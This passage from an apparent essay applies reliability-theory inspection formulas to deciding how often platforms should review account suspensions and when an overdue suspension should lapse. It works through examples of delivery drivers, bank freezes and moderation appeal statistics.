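The justification can end at any time between two reviews. On average it ends about halfway, so the person waits *T*/2 days until someone notices, at a cost of *hT*/2. Since this happens with probability *r* each day, the average total cost per day is approximately

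*c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

More frequent reviews increase the first term and reduce the second. To find the lowest total, set the derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2, to zero. This gives

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

With *c* = $50, *h* = $100 and *r* = 0.01, the best interval between reviews is 10 days. The platform then spends $5 a day on reviews, and the average harm from unnoticed changes is another $5 a day. The assumed review costs more than the quick photo check because a reviewer has to find out whether circumstances have changed.

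The formula takes a square root, so the inputs do not have to be precise. If the daily harm is four times as high, the best interval is half as long. Choosing 14 days instead of 10 raises the daily cost only from $10 to about $10.60, while 30 days raises it to almost $17.

The formula protects restricted people only if *h* measures their loss. A company that counted only its own costs would set *h* close to zero and almost never review anything.

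### Missiles, generators and stock rooms

The formula comes from reliability theory, the study of how and when equipment fails. Engineers needed it for equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (Kamins, 1960) studied how often the military should test its systems to get the most readiness for the money. A missile in storage may have stopped working long ago, and only a test will show it. An unjustified suspension can also go unnoticed, because the account stays locked whether or not there is still a reason for it.

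*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same square-root formula and also gives an exact equation for failures that occur at a constant rate. With the inputs above, the exact answer is 9.8 days instead of 10. The chapter notes that the formula has the same form as a classic one that a shop can use to decide how often to reorder stock, with the cost of placing an order in place of *c*.

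*How Often Should a Machine be Inspected* (Baker, 1990) gives the example of a machine that earns $1,000 a day and has a 1 percent chance of failing each day. Each inspection costs $100 and each repair $5,000. The best interval is 4.66 days, close to the 4.5 days from the simple formula. Inspecting every 10 days instead reduces the average profit only from $906 to $894 a day, so a moderate error in the interval again costs little.

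Unlike a generator, a person can report that something has changed, so a platform that lets users request a new review at any time can schedule reviews less often. It should still schedule some, because some people will not ask. The daily chance that a restriction loses its justification may also change over time. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* makes the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the failure rate. If suspensions are four times as likely to lose their justification in the first month as later, reviewers should check them twice as often in that month.

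### Reviews that miss the problem

So far every review has caught every unjustified restriction. Suppose instead that a reviewer notices one only with probability *p*. The person still waits *T*/2 days on average for the next review, but will then need 1/*p* reviews on average, with *T* days between them. The total wait is *T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1), or *T*(1/*p* − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

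*T* = √(*c*/(*rh*(1/*p* − 1/2)))

If reviewers catch one unjustified restriction in five (*p* = 0.2), the best interval falls from 10 days to about 3.3, and the daily cost rises from $10 to $30. Keeping the 10-day interval would cost $50 a day. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) derives an equivalent result for equipment inspections.

Improving reviews may be cheaper than holding them more often. A review that costs $200 and catches four in five unjustified restrictions should take place about every 16 days, at a total cost of about $24.50 a day. The weak review costs a quarter as much each time, but holding it every 3.3 days brings the total to $30 a day.

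Frequent reviews also create more chances to lift a restriction by mistake. If each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly ending a justified restriction, someone who remains dangerous for 100 days and is reviewed 30 times in that period has about a 45 percent chance of being released early. Kaio and Osaki treat this kind of error in a separate model. The risk of such mistakes is another reason to prefer fewer, more careful reviews in dangerous cases.

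The formula for weak reviews also works only if each review has an independent chance of finding the problem. Ten independent reviews with *p* = 0.2 will all miss it about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰). But if every reviewer copies the one before, as Canadian immigration tribunal members often did, the chance of missing the problem is still 80 percent after ten reviews, and shorter intervals only add cost. A platform should therefore hide earlier decisions from each reviewer until they have recorded a view, and set a maximum duration for the restriction in case this fails.

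### When a late review should end the restriction

To decide whether a restriction should lapse, compare the cost of keeping it with the cost of lifting it. Suppose a review is overdue and will take another *D* days. There is a 2 percent chance that the restriction is wrongful, so keeping it costs 0.02 × *hD* on average. Let *g* be the average cost of wrongly lifting a justified restriction. Since 98 percent of restrictions are justified, a lapse costs 0.98 × *g* on average. It is the better choice when

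*D* > 49*g*/*h*

A delivery company might suspend drivers whose selfies don't match their accounts. If a driver is lending the account to someone else, restoring it until the review might do $2 of harm on average, while a wrongly suspended driver loses $100 a day. With 49 correct suspensions for every wrong one, restoring all 50 accounts would do about $98 of harm (49 × $2), roughly what the wrongly suspended driver loses in one day. The company should therefore let a suspension lapse if it can't review it by the next day.

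Suppose a customer has accused a driver of assault. Most drivers accused of this would not attack anyone in the next few weeks even if the accusation were true, but the harm would be severe if one did. If the average cost of wrongly restoring one of these accounts is $5,000, a lapse is worthwhile only after a further wait of 2,450 days, or almost seven years. The company should therefore not have a lapse rule for these cases. It needs enough reviewers to decide them quickly, because an innocent driver still loses $100 a day.

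The multiplier of 49 depends on the error rate. If 35 percent of the overdue suspensions are wrongful, as in the earlier example of the weak review team, the multiplier is only 1.9, and letting the suspension lapse in the assault case does more good than harm after 93 days. If restoring an account does harm every day until the review, instead of a fixed amount, the length of the delay no longer matters. With 2 percent wrongful, a lapse then does more good than harm only if the daily harm of a mistaken release is less than one forty-ninth of *h*, or about $2 a day for the driver.

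The formula leaves out how a lapse rule affects behaviour. A company may hire more reviewers to avoid having to restore accounts, which would shorten the delay and make the rule more valuable than calculated. But spammers could create so many accounts that the reviewers fall behind and the restrictions on all those accounts lapse. A lapse rule for social media should therefore cover only accounts with some history of ordinary use.

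Partial restoration can avoid much of this conflict. Suppose a bank has frozen an account, *h* is $100 a day, 2 percent of such freezes are wrongful, and wrongly releasing all the money would cost $400 on average. A full release becomes worthwhile only after 196 days. If the bank instead releases enough for rent and food, it might remove 80 percent of the customer's daily harm while creating only 5 percent of the risk. That release would be worthwhile after about 12 days. If the bank freezes only a disputed payment, as the Kerala High Court wanted, most customers have little need for a lapse rule. Partial restoration would be harder to design for the driver accused of assault, since even a delivery without personal contact brings the driver to a customer's door.

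### Objections to calculating

The lapse rule needs only the ratio of two harms. People can compare harms without putting a price on a lost week of work or a missed family visit, which many would object to doing. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* asked survey respondents how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary and three days as bad as a robbery. These answers do not apply to suspended accounts, but a platform could ask drivers and customers similar questions about the harms they face.

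A deadline can also be calculated without estimating harm. In *Scheduling Screening Inspections for Replaceable and Non-Replaceable Systems*, Aral (2007) fixes the number of inspections and looks for the schedule that finds problems soonest. A platform could similarly set a budget for reviews and schedule them to keep unjustified restrictions as short as possible. The budget then becomes the main decision, so this approach is fair only if people outside the company can question the budget.

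A platform that sets a deadline without calculating it still implies a value for each day of unjustified suspension. If a review costs $50 and *r* is 0.01, reviewing suspensions every 30 days is best only if an unjustified day costs the user about $11. Working backwards like this may be the most practical use of the formula, because a company may find it hard to say what a day is worth but would have difficulty defending $11 to a driver who loses $100 a day.

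A more fundamental objection is that a right belongs to each person and should not depend on an average. Someone who has done nothing wrong gains little from knowing that the platform has minimised its total costs. Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge that many thoughtful people think the state should never jail a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime, whatever the numbers.

US courts consider average cases when they decide what procedure people are owed. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Justice Powell (1976) weighed the private interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards against the government's interest, including its costs. He wrote that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The US Supreme Court therefore let the government stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing, even though a final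 decision could take more than a year. But people who won their case received all the missed payments. A driver who gets an account back often receives nothing for the lost shifts, so the argument from averages is weaker for drivers.

Rights should set the longest permitted deadline, and the calculation should only be used to shorten it. If a law guarantees everyone a review within seven days, a platform could use the calculation to shorten the deadline to two days for drivers' benefit, but not to extend it to 20 days for its own. Calculations can also favour liberty. Stevenson and Mayson concluded from theirs that the danger of future crime almost never justifies jailing someone before trial.

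An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 daily restrictions affect people with darker skin, whom a face-matching system gets wrong 11 percent of the time, and that the error rate for the other 9,000 is 1 percent. The overall rate is still 2 percent, but letting a restriction lapse does more good than harm after about 8*g*/*h* days for the first group and only after 99*g*/*h* days for everyone else. Aral likewise found that a schedule designed for a whole population may not suit every part of it. Fixing the system's higher error rate for people with darker skin is a better remedy here than adjusting the deadline.

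The calculation depends on error rates that platforms rarely know. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. That is about 10.6 percent of the appeals but 0.4 percent of all bans, and the true share of wrongful bans could lie between these figures or outside them. Reversal rates also vary greatly between companies. For the second half of 2025, Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* lists reversals in 9.6 percent of complaints at YouTube and 93.5 percent at the online retailer SHEIN. Not everyone who is wrongly restricted manages to complain. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey in which social media users who wanted to appeal often found no instructions.

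*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes a related problem in systems that send only some cases to people. The company learns the right answer only for cases that a person reviews, so it knows little about mistakes among the rest. Lykouris and Weng propose sending reviewers some extra cases just to learn from them. They assume that reviewers always find the right answer, which is too optimistic for account suspensions.

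A random audit can provide a first estimate of the share of restrictions that are wrongful. Checking 1,000 restrictions at 12 minutes each takes only 200 hours, a tenth of one day's review work in the example. If careful reviewers find 20 wrongful ones, the true rate probably lies between 1.2 and 3.1 percent. The multiplier in the lapse rule is then between about 30 and 80, rather than exactly 49. That range is wide but still separates the selfie mismatch from the alleged assault. Auditing a sample of older restrictions can estimate *r* in the same way.

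Finally, a system can reimpose a restriction as soon as someone lifts it, and the clock may start again. Suppose each review takes two days and the system wrongly suspends the person again after half of the reviews that lift a suspension. The average total wait is then four days, and it rises to 20 days if the system does this after nine in ten of those reviews. Resuming the old clock would count the extra days but wouldn't prevent them, so the platform should also require an employee to approve any new suspension on the same grounds, such as the driver's outdated photo, before it takes effect.
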